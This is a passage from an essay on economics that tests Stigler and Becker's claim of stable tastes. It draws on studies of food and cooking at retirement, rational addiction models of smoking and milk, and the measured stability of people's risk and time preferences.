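So Becker no longer claims that tastes for goods do not change, but he still claims that they change in regular ways that economists can model. He thereby gives up the discipline the 1977 paper imposed by requiring every change in behaviour to come through prices and incomes. In a passage that Altman quotes, Becker says that preferences and constraints "no longer have independent influences on behavior", because the two kinds of capital are "constraints that operate through preferences." Pollak recalls that he and Watkins argued in 1993 that rational-actor models are set apart by a sharp distinction between preferences and opportunities, whereas cultural explanations bond the two together like elements in a chemical compound. By that standard, Becker's later theory looks rather like a cultural explanation.

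### Retirement and the price of a meal

Pollak's remark about semantics concerns unobserved technology, so the best reply is to observe it. According to Pollak, a researcher who wants to estimate how an hour of parental reading affects a child's comprehension needs a measure of comprehension and data on all the other inputs that tend to accompany reading, such as conversation at dinner. The commodity must also be narrow, because she can test reading comprehension but probably can't measure "child quality".

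Food is a good candidate for separating shadow prices from tastes, since researchers can record what a household spends, how long it spends cooking and what it eats. Many studies had found that people spend less on food when they retire, even when they expected to retire. This was puzzling, because people who plan ahead should save enough to avoid a sudden drop in their standard of living. In the household production account, retired people spend less because they have more time to shop around and cook meals they used to buy. A change in tastes could also explain the drop, if retired people lose interest in food.

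Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst tested this in 2005. *Changes in Nutrient Intake at Retirement* (Stephens and Toohey 2018) describes their study and repeats it with the original data. Aguiar and Hurst used two American government surveys, from 1989–91 and 1994–96, in which people reported everything they ate over two or three days. They compared retired and working people aged 57 to 71. A simple comparison could mislead because impatient people may both save less and retire earlier, so Aguiar and Hurst used age to predict who would be retired. Retirement rises sharply from 62, the earliest age for a Social Security pension.

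Aguiar and Hurst found that retired households spent less on food, ate out less and spent more time shopping and preparing meals, but ate about as well. The estimated change in calories was economically small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Home Production, Consumption, and Labor Supply* reports the same conclusion about diet quality and adds that detailed time diaries confirm the shift towards home production. Aguiar and Hurst also built an index that predicts people's long-run income from what they eat. The index did not fall at retirement, but it did fall in unemployment, which also gives people free time but more often brings an unexpected loss of income.

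These results could have been different. If retired people simply cared less about food, we would expect them to eat less and would have no reason to expect them to cook more. Aguiar and Hurst measured the inputs and the output separately, so they did not have to infer the price of a meal from the spending they wanted to explain.

Stephens and Toohey then found evidence against the result on diets. Using the same approach with data on male household heads from American surveys covering 1971 to 2012, they estimated that retirement reduces calorie intake by about 16 per cent, compared with a change of about 2 per cent in Aguiar and Hurst's two surveys.

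Stephens and Toohey trace the difference mainly to the 1989–91 survey. It recorded individuals' food in the same way as the 1987–88 survey, which only 34 per cent of households answered and whose data an expert panel advised researchers not to use. Reported intake was unusually low in both surveys and hardly declined with age. Between ages 57 and 71, it fell by about 6 calories per year of age in the 1989–91 survey and about 20 in the redesigned 1994–96 survey. Leaving out the two weak surveys raises the estimated fall at retirement to about 19 per cent. Stephens and Toohey also argue that the food index, as constructed, understates changes in diet. Their corrected index falls more at retirement than in unemployment.

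Stephens and Toohey's estimates, like Aguiar and Hurst's, compare people of different ages, so they count any decline in appetite between 57 and 71 as an effect of retirement. Simple comparisons of retired and working men show smaller falls in intake, though intake falls in every survey. But Stephens and Toohey also used data that follow the same people over time, with a method that allows for a steady decline in eating with age, and intake still fell at retirement. They cite a 2017 study by Been, Rohwedder and Hurd that found little sign of households replacing what they had stopped buying with home-made goods.

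The better evidence therefore suggests that home production makes up for at most part of the cut in food spending. This weakens the shadow-price explanation of retirement, but it is also the strongest reply to Pollak's charge of semantics, because no calorie count could have contradicted an explanation by "style". The lower intake does not show that tastes changed, either. Stephens and Toohey think many households had saved too little, which is another constraint, although a waning interest in food would also reduce intake. Wealth records could help to separate these two explanations, since people who had saved plenty should not need to eat less.

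The extra hours in the kitchen can also be explained in more than one way. Time diaries record that a retired man spent an hour making stew, but not whether he was saving the price of a ready meal or had found time for a hobby.

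## Addiction and smoking as tests of prices against tastes

Cigarettes are a better test case than home cooking because shops post the price, governments change it by known amounts on known dates, and surveys have asked people for decades how much they smoke and what they think smoking does to them. Some economists have assumed that smokers' underlying tastes never change and tested the implications of that assumption, while others have allowed the taste for tobacco to change and estimated how much it must have changed.

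### Past smoking in a fixed utility function

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, kept the 1977 idea that past use builds up a stock, and assumed that the user takes this stock into account when planning her consumption over her whole life. Her utility at any moment is *u*(*y*, *c*, *S*), where *c* is her consumption of the addictive good, *y* is her consumption of everything else and *S* is the stock. The function *u* never changes. Each cigarette adds to *S*, which wears off at a rate *δ*. If the good is harmful, a larger stock lowers her utility or her earnings, and she knows this. To her, the full price of a cigarette is the shop price plus the money value of the harm it will do her later.

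Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted if consuming more now leads her to consume more later. Past smoking affects present smoking in two opposite ways. It makes another cigarette more desirable, but it also raises the full price, because further smoking does more harm to someone who has already smoked a lot. The first effect is larger when

(*σ* + 2*δ*) *α<sub>cS</sub>* > −*α<sub>SS</sub>*.

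Here *α<sub>cS</sub>* is how much the stock raises the marginal utility of smoking. The negative number *α<sub>SS</sub>* measures how quickly the harm grows, and *σ* is the rate at which she discounts the future. Suppose *α<sub>cS</sub>* is 1, *α<sub>SS</sub>* is −0.5 and the stock wears off at 10 per cent a year. For a patient woman with a *σ* of 0.05, the left side is 0.25, so past smoking makes her smoke less. Her impatient brother has the same *u* but a *σ* of 0.4, so his left side is 0.6 and he can become addicted.

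When the first effect is strong enough, there is a critical level of the stock. People above it smoke more and more until they settle at a high level, and people below it smoke less and less until they quit. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke only a little, and how a temporary strain such as fighting in Vietnam can leave someone permanently addicted. They explain differences among people with no history of use by letting stressful events add to the stock directly, which an economist can test with records of divorces and lost jobs.

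The new theory also reversed a conclusion about heroin. In 1977 Stigler and Becker expected higher prices mainly to take money from addicts. In Becker and Murphy's 1988 model, a lasting price rise tends to have a larger long-run effect on the use of more addictive goods, because each cut in use weakens the desire for the next dose. They therefore expected severe punishments that greatly raise the cost of heroin to reduce demand substantially in the long run. Both models hold tastes fixed, so fixed tastes alone do not imply either conclusion. The conclusion depends on how past use enters the model. The evidence on smoking favours the later model. *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking* (Chaloupka 1990) found that more addicted smokers responded more to price in the long run.

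### An equation in past and future smoking

Because present and future smoking reinforce each other, a forward-looking smoker who learns that cigarettes will cost more next year should cut down now, while a myopic smoker, who ignores the future, has no reason to. Becker and Murphy thought this was a major way to tell the two apart.

The usual test works as follows. Suppose only last year's smoking matters, and a smoker's utility from *C<sub>t</sub>* packets this year is

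*aC<sub>t</sub>* − ½*bC<sub>t</sub>*² + *kC<sub>t</sub>C*<sub>*t*−1</sub> − ½*dC*<sub>*t*−1</sub>².

The term with *k* makes smoking more enjoyable for those who smoked last year, and the term with *d* is the harm from last year's smoking. One more packet this year adds *a* − *bC<sub>t</sub>* + *kC*<sub>*t*−1</sub> to her utility now and *kC*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *dC<sub>t</sub>* next year, which she multiplies by a discount factor *β*. She smokes until the total equals *λP<sub>t</sub>*, the price of a packet times the marginal utility of money. Rearranging gives

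*C<sub>t</sub>* = *θC*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *βθC*<sub>*t*+1</sub> − *φP<sub>t</sub>* + constant,

where *θ* = *k*/(*b* + *βd*) and *φ* = *λ*/(*b* + *βd*). If *θ* is 0.4 and *β* is 0.9, a smoker who plans to smoke 10 fewer packets next year because of an announced tax will smoke 3.6 fewer this year. For a myopic smoker *β* is zero and next year's smoking drops out of the equation.

One check on the equation is to divide the coefficient on next year's smoking by the coefficient on last year's, which should give a believable discount factor. *Rational Addiction to Soda by Obesity Status* (Reed, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the discount rates economists have obtained this way are often unrealistic and vary wildly.

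The equation is also hard to estimate. A stressful job that lasts three years will raise smoking in all three, which looks like addiction even if smoking one cigarette doesn't affect the desire for another. Economists therefore try to use only the variation in past and future smoking that past and future prices explain, a technique called instrumental variables.

Becker, Grossman and Murphy (1994), in *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction*, applied this method to yearly cigarette sales in American states. Their results supported the theory. Smokers appeared to look ahead, and the long-run price elasticity was almost twice the short-run one. A lasting price rise that cut smoking by 4 per cent at first would eventually cut it by nearly 8 per cent. Chaloupka found that younger and less educated people behaved much more myopically than others.

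### Foresight without stable preferences

These tests are about foresight, which is different from stable taste. Becker and Murphy acknowledged that their definition of rationality formally covers someone who discounts the future so heavily that she ignores it. So if smokers had failed the tests, an economist could have concluded that they were extremely impatient and still assumed that their tastes were fixed.

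Passing the test does not establish fixed tastes either. Gruber and Koszegi (2000), in *Is Addiction "Rational"?*, studied American tax rises that legislators had passed but that had not yet taken effect. Sales figures can mislead here because smokers may stock up before the price rises. They found that smoking itself fell before the taxes took effect, as the theory predicts. But they also showed that people whose preferences are inconsistent over time would look ahead in the same way.

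Suppose a cigarette gives a smoker pleasure worth 5 at once and does harm worth 8 a year later, and she gives everything in the future half the weight of the present. On Monday, she weighs Tuesday's cigarette as 2.5 of pleasure against 4 of harm, so she plans not to smoke it. On Tuesday, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, so she compares 5 with 4 and smokes. She still cares about the future, and if the later harm were worth 11, she would compare 5 with 5.5 on Tuesday and abstain.

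Her ranking of the same two options reversed between Monday and Tuesday, though nothing had changed except that a day had passed. Stigler and Becker would have counted that as a change in taste, as they did ordinary impatience. Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, explain that the consistent and inconsistent versions of the model have solutions of the same form, so Gruber and Koszegi's approach does not provide a sharp test between them.

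This weakens Becker and Murphy's answer to the objection that their theory differs only in language from theories of changing preferences. They replied that in many rival theories different personalities fight for control of a person's behaviour, whereas in theirs present and future use are parts of one consistent plan. The response to future prices was supposed to reveal this plan, but people can respond that way without one. Piccoli and Tiezzi later derived a test that can separate consistent smokers from inconsistent ones who do not foresee their own reversals. According to Reed and colleagues, their data on Russian smokers did not reject consistency. That is mildly encouraging for fixed tastes, though the data may just have been too weak to reject it.

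Some of the fall in smoking before a cigarette tax takes effect could also come from persuasion, not just from the expected rise in price. To pass such a tax, politicians usually have to argue publicly that people should smoke less, and some smokers may respond to the argument. According to *Price Isn't Everything*, a study of taxes on goods such as cigarettes, researchers can easily mistake such influences for effects of price, and allowing for them substantially reduces the estimated response to the tax itself.

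### Milk, eggs and oranges

A good test of addiction should not find it in goods that aren't addictive. *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (Auld and Grootendorst, 2004) applied the standard equation to Canadian national data on cigarettes, milk, eggs and oranges. All three foods looked rationally addictive, and milk looked more addictive than cigarettes.

To find out why, they simulated consumers who responded to current prices and had no addiction or foresight. Estimates of the standard equation tended to indicate rational addiction in these consumers too. This happened when consumption was highly persistent from year to year, when even a little of the variation in prices was a response to demand, when researchers used more instruments than the equation needed, and when they imposed common restrictions on its coefficients.

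The first of these problems is easy to reproduce. Suppose that prices play no role and that each year's milk consumption differs from its average by 0.9 times the previous year's difference, plus a random shock. Nobody in this example plans ahead, but consumption in 1971 will usually be close to consumption in both 1970 and 1972. A simple regression on the years before and after therefore gives each a coefficient of 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.5. Under the rational-addiction model, those coefficients would imply that people are strongly addicted to milk and care about next year as much as this one. Instrumental variables are supposed to prevent this error, but in the simulations they often didn't. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that national yearly figures will often be too weak to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence.

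Dragone and Raggi blamed the standard equation, not the theory. The equation is a condition that the optimal plan must satisfy in each year, but many other paths also satisfy it, including some on which consumption grows without limit. On the only path that leads to a steady level of consumption, present consumption depends on past consumption and on past, present and future prices. The equation for that path has no term for future consumption, so people show that they are forward-looking by responding to next year's price.

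They tested this version on simulated data and found that it did not mistake persistence for foresight. Then they applied it to the Canadian data, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

| | Last year's consumption | This year's price | Next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 (0.100) | −0.093 (0.045) | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 (0.160) | −0.478 (0.175) | 0.285 (0.169) |
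| Eggs | 0.832 (0.088) | −0.087 (0.052) | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 (0.134) | −0.634 (0.142) | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but next year's price has a statistically significant effect only for cigarettes. Dragone and Raggi concluded that cigarettes fit the theory of rational addiction and that milk is merely habitual.

The cigarette result is clear, but the milk result is less so. The estimated effect of next year's price is twice as large for milk as for cigarettes, but it is not statistically significant because the estimate is so imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval from about −0.05 to 0.62. The simulations followed each consumer for 500 periods, whereas the Canadian cigarette series begins in 1968 and covered fewer than 40 years when Auld and Grootendorst published. Dragone and Raggi also treated trends in the data differently, and they suspect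 this explains some of the change in results.

Reed and colleagues compared the two equations using purchases by several thousand American households from 2013 to 2018. The standard equation classified 30.2 per cent of households as rationally addicted to low-fat milk and 21.4 per cent as addicted to sugary soda. With the newer equation, the figures fell to 2.34 and 1.01 per cent. That is a large improvement, but both figures exceed the 0.25 per cent or so that Reed and colleagues calculate would arise by chance, and milk still looks more addictive than soda. In one version of the newer test, milk also appeared addictive among normal-weight and overweight households, though not when the researchers used instrumental variables. They concluded that the paradox may not be wholly solved.

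Purchases are also an imperfect measure of consumption, because people store things. Reed and colleagues describe a model by Gordon and Sun that allows for both addiction and stockpiling. Stockpiling alone explained purchases of butter and crackers well, but both were needed to explain purchases of cigarettes. Across these studies, cigarettes repeatedly pass tests that ordinary groceries mostly fail. The theory therefore has some content, though the original equation supplied much less of it than economists had supposed.

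### British smokers from 1980 to 2000

Becker and Murphy held the utility function fixed and looked for foresight. Adams and colleagues instead looked for the smallest change in the taste for tobacco that could account for what British smokers bought.

They used a national survey of household spending from every second year between 1980 and 2000, and studied people aged 25 to 35 in 1980. Few smokers start after 25, so the population of smokers should have been fairly stable. They divided people into those who left school at the minimum age and those who stayed longer. Within each group, they ranked people by the share of their spending that went on tobacco, and called those at the 55th percentile light smokers, those at the 65th moderate smokers and those at the 75th heavy smokers. The survey interviewed different people each year, so they had to assume that neither prices nor changing tastes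 altered the ranking of smokers within a group.

The table gives tobacco's estimated share of each group's budget, after adjusting for the growth of incomes.

| | Less educated, 1980 | Less educated, 2000 | More educated, 1980 | More educated, 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light smokers | 6.7% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Moderate smokers | 8.3% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| Heavy smokers | 10.7% | 9.4% | 7.1% | 2.5% |

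Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods over these years, but price alone could not account for the fall in smoking in any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the more educated moved further away from tobacco. This difference by education was statistically significant, unlike the difference among heavy smokers. Adams and colleagues also separated heavy drinkers from light ones and found that the taste for tobacco hardly changed among people who both smoked and drank heavily.

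*The effect of taxes and information on the demand for smoking*, a blog post on a lecture by Richard Blundell, who co-wrote the study, draws a sharper conclusion. It attributes almost all of the fall in smoking among heavy smokers to price, and finds the larger shift in taste among lighter, more educated smokers. In its calculation, the less educated heavy smokers spent a roughly constant share of their budget on tobacco while the price rose by 80 per cent, so they must have bought about 1/1.8, or 56 per cent, as much as before, a fall of 44 per cent.

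That is a fair account of how much they cut back, but it does not show that their tastes stayed the same. The method gives only a lower bound on the change in taste, so Adams and colleagues could not say what percentage of the fall was due to taste rather than price. Even that lower bound was statistically distinguishable from zero in some years. The lack of a significant difference between the two groups of heavy smokers is not strong evidence that they were similar. By the same arithmetic, the more educated heavy smokers cut their purchases by about 80 per cent.

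Adams and colleagues used data from every second year partly to reduce the influence of habit. But if the effects of past smoking last longer than two years, Becker and Murphy's theory suggests that people who cut back when prices rose would want fewer cigarettes later, and the estimates would show a change of taste even though *u* had never changed.

### A changed taste or a changed belief

Adams and colleagues expected tastes to change because people were learning that smoking is dangerous. In the surveys they cite, the share of respondents who believed that smoking causes heart disease rose from 25.8 per cent in 1984 to 80.6 per cent in 1996. It rose from 45.2 to 83.3 per cent among the more educated and from 39.8 to 72.4 per cent among the less educated. The 1984 figures cannot all describe the same sample and question, since the overall share is lower than the share in either group,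 but all three comparisons show a large increase.

Suppose a packet of cigarettes costs £3 and a smoker would pay £1 to avoid the harm she thinks it does, so its full price to her is £4. She then reads that smoking damages the heart and raises her estimate of the harm to £3, which makes the full price £6. She will now smoke as little as she would have if she had never read the news and the shop had raised the price to £5. Her purchases are the same whether the change is described as a £2 fall in her willingness to pay, which Adams and colleagues would call a change of taste, or as a £2 rise in the full price with her taste unchanged, as Becker and Murphy would describe it.

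Becker and Murphy's description suits the 1977 thesis better in this example. The smoker likes cigarettes and fears heart disease as much as before, and only her belief about how one leads to the other has changed. In Bradley's classification, this is the mildest kind of preference change, and it is compatible with fixed tastes. This explanation extends the rule of looking only to prices and incomes, because the shop price doesn't show the harm a smoker expects. Economists therefore have to measure such beliefs separately, as the surveys did.

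If smokers quit because they came to find the smell disgusting or no longer wanted to be the sort of person who smokes, their tastes changed, and Stigler and Becker's 1977 claim that tastes are as stable as the Rocky Mountains is false for tobacco. Becker's later theory could attribute the change to social capital, but the 1977 claim would still be false.

Researchers could separate the two explanations by following individual smokers. Someone who already believed in 1980 that smoking causes heart disease had less to learn from later campaigns. If changes in belief led people to smoke less, she should have cut back less than a smoker who was persuaded later. If both cut back equally at the same prices, something other than that belief must have changed. Adams and colleagues thought the differences in awareness between education levels suggested a link between information and taste, but left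 the formal test to later work.

The evidence that health information affected smoking is stronger than the evidence that nothing else did. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking had reduced cigarette consumption per person by 34 per cent after 11 years. They argued that smokers who cared nothing for the future would not have responded to news of distant harm. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 also fell by more than a third between 1964 and 1975, although young people are reputed to be impatient.

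Becker and Murphy then had to explain why education became a much stronger predictor of not smoking after the report. One explanation they offered is that more educated people tend to discount the future less, which is also partly why they stay in education. In 1977, Stigler and Becker had claimed that tastes are both stable and identical across people. This explanation is compatible with the first claim but not the second, because how much people care about their own future is a preference.

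An economist determined to keep tastes identical could look for a constraint that has the same effect as impatience. Becker and Murphy suggest the finite length of life. A person who does not discount the future, but knows that she will die, behaves roughly as if her discount rate were one divided by her remaining years of life. With 50 years left the rate is 2 per cent, and with 45 it is about 2.2 per cent. A gap of a few years in life expectancy would therefore make very little difference to how much two smokers care about heart disease.

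## Whether measured risk and time preferences last over time

Becker and Murphy explained smoking partly by how much people care about their own future. The 1977 paper had excluded this preference, since Stigler and Becker thought that stable preferences ruled out discounting the future. They knew of no significant behaviour that time preference had helped to explain, and said that with more space they would have argued that it hinders explanation, for instance of how people spread their resources over their lives. They also set aside attitudes to risk, calling the literature on them "one of the richest sources of ad hoc assumptions concerning tastes."

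Researchers have since measured both preferences many times, usually applying a weaker standard than Stigler and Becker did. Someone who discounts next year's pleasures by 10 per cent at both 30 and 50 fails the 1977 standard, even though her time preference has not changed. Meier and Sprenger (2015) point out in *Temporal Stability of Time Preferences* that even inconsistent preferences can be stable. The smoker who gives everything in the future half weight may still do so ten years later.

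### Questions, lotteries and money now or later

The simplest way to measure a person's attitude to risk is to ask her whether she is generally willing to take risks or tries to avoid them. Researchers also ask how often people do risky things, such as how many times they drank alcohol in the past week.

Economists have relied more on choice tasks. In a price list, a participant chooses between a safer and a riskier lottery in each of several rows. Caferra, Morone and Pierno (2025), in *Experimental methods*, used a list of ten rows in which the safer lottery pays 12 or 10 units and the riskier one 22 or 0.5. The chance of the higher prize is the same in both lotteries, and falls from 100 per cent in the first row to 10 per cent in the last. The riskier lottery pays more on average in six rows, so someone who cares only about the average payoff picks the safer one four times. Anyone who picks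 it more often is averse to risk.

In a quicker task, people make a single choice among several gambles. In *Time-varying risk and time preferences*, Goossens and Knoef (2025) asked Dutch adults to choose either €5,600 for certain or one of five coin tosses, which ranged from one paying €4,800 or €7,200 to one paying €400 or €14,000.

To measure time preference, researchers ask participants to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. Suppose a woman is indifferent between $40 now and $50 in a month, so a month's wait reduces the money's value to 0.8 of what it was. Some of that reduction may come from the delay itself, and some from extra weight she gives to immediate money. To separate the two, researchers also offer her a choice in which both dates are in the future. If she is indifferent between $48 in six months and $50 in seven, her monthly discount factor is 48/50,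 or 0.96. Her present-bias factor is then 0.8/0.96, or about 0.83. A value of 1 would mean that she gives no extra weight to immediate money.

Measured risk and time preferences describe choices about money, so they can change when a person's circumstances do. Meier and Sprenger mention a study of surveys from the 1970s in which people's discount rates rose with inflation. Someone who expects prices to rise quickly needs more dollars next year to buy the same things, so she can ask for more without having become less patient.

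### A stable average and a stable ranking

A preference can look stable in a group's average or in how its members compare with one another. Suppose Ann, Bea and Carl rate their willingness to take risks at 2, 5 and 8 out of ten. After a recession they answer 1, 4 and 7. All three have become more cautious, but the correlation between their old and new answers is a perfect 1, because the gaps between them are unchanged. If Ann and Carl had instead exchanged answers, the average would still be 5 but the correlation would be −1.

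The claim that each person's tastes are fixed therefore needs evidence of both kinds, but most large studies provide only one. Psychologists tend to report correlations, which don't change when everybody's tastes shift equally. Economists who compare a population before and after some event often report averages, which can stay the same when people's tastes move in opposite directions.

### The ranking of people by risk preference

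Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) assembled the largest collection of evidence on rankings in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*. It covers 358 measures of risk preference from 33 long-running panels, with 579,114 respondents who answered the same questions at least twice. The researchers calculated 74,264 correlations between earlier and later answers, up to 20 years apart, separately for men and women and for each age group.

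Random error and real change both reduce such a correlation, but in different ways. Error reduces it as much after a week as after ten years, whereas change builds up. Bagaïni and colleagues used a model that exploits this difference. The correlation after *t* years is

*r<sub>t</sub>* = *R* [1 − *c*(1 − *s<sup>t</sup>*)].

*R* is the measure's reliability, the share of the variation between people that is not random error. *c* is the share of that reliable variation that can change, and *s* is the fraction of the changeable part that carries over from one year to the next. If *R* is 0.61, *c* is 0.5 and *s* is 0.8, the correlation between two measurements of the same people is about 0.55 after one year and 0.34 after ten. It never falls below 0.305, because half of the reliable variation is permanent.

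Average reliability was 0.61 for self-rated willingness to take risks, 0.60 for reported behaviour and 0.25 for choice tasks. Self-ratings were a little less stable than the main personality traits, and were most stable in middle age. Choice tasks were less reliable than even questions about moods and feelings, although choice tasks usually combine several choices and most of the survey questions were single items. There is also much less evidence on choice tasks, which account for only 1,674 of the correlations.

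The figures for reported behaviour vary widely around their average, from 0.18 for ethical risks to 0.91 for smoking. The figure for smoking is weak evidence of a lasting taste for risk, because addiction can keep people smoking whatever they think of risk in general. Behaviour also depends on opportunity, since a person needs a car to drive recklessly.

A reliability of 0.25 means that three quarters of the variation between people's results is random error. Most of that error would appear even if people repeated the task the same afternoon, so it doesn't show that their tastes have changed. Some of it comes from misunderstanding. Caferra and colleagues had 97 students make risky choices, practise for 24 rounds with dice and then choose again. Students who made mistakes recording the practice rounds of a price list tended to become more cautious, but this did not happen with a simpler task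 that involved a single choice among gambles. An economist who saw only the two sets of choices might have concluded that those students' taste for risk had changed.

Some choice tasks give much more stable results than the average. *Measuring time and risk preferences*, which tested one task for risk and one for discounting, reports high reliability and remarkable stability over time. So the low average is partly due to how researchers have designed and run these tasks, and better tasks may yet show that people's underlying attitudes are fairly steady.

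### How much disagreement noise can explain

If people have one lasting attitude to risk, different ways of measuring it should agree. Bagaïni and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.17 between measures, and about 0.1 between measures of different types.

Noisy measures can't agree closely even when they track the same thing. Suppose each of two measures equals a person's true attitude plus an error, and the errors are unrelated to the attitude and to each other. The measures then have only the attitude in common, and the correlation between them is the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For a self-rating and a choice task, that is

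√(0.61 × 0.25) ≈ 0.39.

The observed correlation was 0.15. Dividing 0.15 by 0.39 gives about 0.38, which estimates how closely the two would agree if neither contained any error. The same calculation for each pair of types gives these results:

| Measures compared | Highest correlation noise allows | Observed correlation | Observed ÷ highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two choice tasks | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
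| Two self-ratings | 0.61 | 0.41 | 0.67 |
| Two reports of behaviour | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Self-rating and choice task | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Self-rating and reported behaviour | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Reported behaviour and choice task | 0.39 | 0.02 | 0.05 |

The last column is only rough, because the averages mix measures from many areas of life, but it suggests that choice tasks agree with one another almost as well as their noise allows. This may be partly because nearly all of them are about money. The disagreement between self-ratings and reported behaviour is harder to attribute to noise, since both are fairly reliable but hardly agree. Bagaïni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They found that differences in reliability accounted for less than 1 per cent of the variation in how well measures agreed, compared with 11.2 per cent for whether they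 concerned the same area of life and 7.5 per cent for whether they were of the same type.

This limits what the stability of self-ratings can do for an economist who wants to hold preferences fixed. She needs a stable ranking of the gambles people face, and the most stable measure is people's description of themselves. With a correlation of 0.15, that description accounts for about 2 per cent of the differences in what people choose in the tasks. People may have a lasting view of themselves as bold or timid that has little to do with how they choose between lotteries. (Whether one person's real choices about insurance, savings and health fit together is a separate question.)

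### Choosing between money now and money later

Researchers have followed time preferences less often than risk preferences. Meier and Sprenger studied clients of a Boston centre that offers free help with tax returns to people on low and moderate incomes. In 2007 and again in 2008, clients made 22 choices between $50 later and a smaller sum, from $14 to $49, sooner. One participant in ten received what she had chosen in one of the 22, which gave people a reason to answer honestly. The main analysis left out people whose answers conflicted, such as someone who took $40 now but turned down $45 now for the same later payment. This left 1,446 sets of answers.

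Meier and Sprenger estimated an average present-bias factor of 0.712 and an average monthly discount factor of 0.954 in 2007, and their estimates for 2008 differed by less than 0.01. At face value, these figures are very far from the zero discounting that Stigler and Becker expected. About 55 per cent of people preferred $35 at once to $50 in a month, though some of them may have had a bill to pay.

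Individuals' answers were less stable than the averages. Of the people who took part in 2007, 203 returned a year later and gave internally consistent answers in both years. They made the same choice 73 per cent of the time, and the correlation between their choices in the two years was 0.46. The correlation was 0.36 for the present-bias factor and 0.25 for the discount factor. The averages could remain stable while individuals' answers changed because errors in opposite directions cancel out in a large group. Even a very noisy task can therefore detect a change in a population's average.

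Participants had let Meier and Sprenger see their tax returns, so the two could check unusually well whether changed circumstances explained the changed answers, as Stigler and Becker's rule requires. Incomes had risen by at least 30 per cent for 54 of the 203 people and fallen by at least that much for 35. But changes in income, employment, family size and expected tax refunds mostly did not predict who became more patient. Together with age, sex, education and other characteristics, these changes explained between 3 and 8 per cent of the variation.

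Either some people's time preferences changed for reasons that tax returns don't record, or they answered carelessly in one of the years. Meier and Sprenger simulated people whose preferences never changed but who sometimes chose by mistake. When they set the rate of mistakes near the level in earlier studies, the simulated choices had a correlation of 0.45 between years, almost exactly what they had observed in the real participants. With the higher rate they estimated from their own data, the correlation was only 0.09. So a correlation well below 1 is compatible with perfectly stable preferences, but nobody knows the true rate of mistakes well enough to say that mistakes explain all the differences between years. The 203 people were older and better paid than the clients who did not return, and their preferences may have been steadier than those clients' preferences.

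### Daily answers during the pandemic

Goossens and Knoef asked whether measurements a year apart are too infrequent to show how preferences change. In March and December 2020 they surveyed Dutch people aged 40 to 70, with some answering on each day. Participants divided €10,000 between an earlier and a later payment 20 times, with different interest rates, delays and chances of receiving the later payment. Goossens and Knoef used these choices to jointly estimate each person's risk aversion, present bias and discount rate.

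They describe the sample as 2,266 individuals, which is 2,020 people in March plus 246 of the same people again in December. Comparing the two months, they found no significant change. The median coefficient of risk aversion was 1.687 in March and 1.688 in December, and the median discount rate was 2.3 per cent a year in March and 2.4 per cent in December. (The Boston estimates imply about 75 per cent. Goossens and Knoef suggest that their larger sums and longer delays made people look more patient, so it makes little sense to compare levels of patience across studies with different methods.)

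The answers behind these averages varied from day to day with the news. On days when hospital admissions for COVID-19 had risen faster, people were more averse to risk, less biased towards the present and more patient. A very large rise of 73 percentage points in the daily growth of admissions was associated with a fall in the median discount rate from 2.3 to 0.8 per cent and a rise in risk aversion from 1.687 to 1.774. The change in risk aversion is small in practice. Leaving aside other income, someone with the lower figure would value a coin toss paying €4,000 or €8,800 at about €5,630, and someone with the higher figure would value it at about €5,590.

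There is only limited evidence that any one person's preferences changed. Each participant answered at most once a month, so the daily pattern mostly compares different people on different days. Among the 246 who answered twice, the estimated within-person effects were not significant at the 5 per cent level, but they were too imprecise to rule out effects as large as those in the full sample. Everyone who answered on a given day had heard the same national figure, so the strength of the March evidence depends more on the number of days, 30, than on the number of people, 2,020. Across those days, the correlations between admissions and the three preferences ranged from 0.35 to 0.42, with *p*-values between 0.02 and 0.06.

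Goossens and Knoef also gave participants simpler measures, including the choice among gambles and questions about how impulsive they were, and these did not vary with admissions. They think the simpler measures are too coarse to pick up small daily changes. That is plausible for a task with only six possible answers, but the changes might also be specific to the one complicated task that showed them.

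Even if the movement is real, it need not be a change in taste. Goossens and Knoef suggest that people became more patient because the future looked more uncertain and they wanted to save for it. A person with fixed preferences would do the same. Goossens and Knoef could rule out a change in one other belief, because people's estimates of how long they would live did not vary with admissions.

### Living through a crash

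Americans who grew up in the Depression of the 1930s have a reputation for avoiding the stock market for the rest of their lives. In *Depression Babies*, Malmendier and Nagel (2009) tested whether bad years have such lasting effects. They combined American surveys of household finances from the 1960s onwards with the yearly returns on stocks and bonds since each household head was born. People who had lived through low stock returns said they were less willing to take financial risks, were less likely to own stocks and, if they owned any, held a smaller share of their savings in them.

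The surveys questioned different households each time, so Malmendier and Nagel compared old and young people in the same year. In the early 1980s, after a poor decade for stocks, young people held relatively few of them. Their parents' generation had lived through that decade too, but also remembered better times. In the late 1990s, after years of high returns, relatively many young people owned stocks. Age alone can't explain the gap between old and young, because the gap changed with what each group had lived through.

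In a summary of the study, Malmendier and Nagel applied their estimates to the crash of 2008, when American stocks lost about 36 per cent after inflation. They calculated that the crash would lower the share of 60-year-olds who own stocks by about 3 percentage points and the share of 30-year-olds by about 6, from roughly 20 per cent. For someone aged 30 in 2009, the 2008 return makes up 6.7 per cent of weighted experience that year, 3.8 per cent ten years later and 1.7 per cent twenty years after that. If ownership responds in proportion, the effect fades slowly, from 6 points to about 3.4 and then to 1.5.

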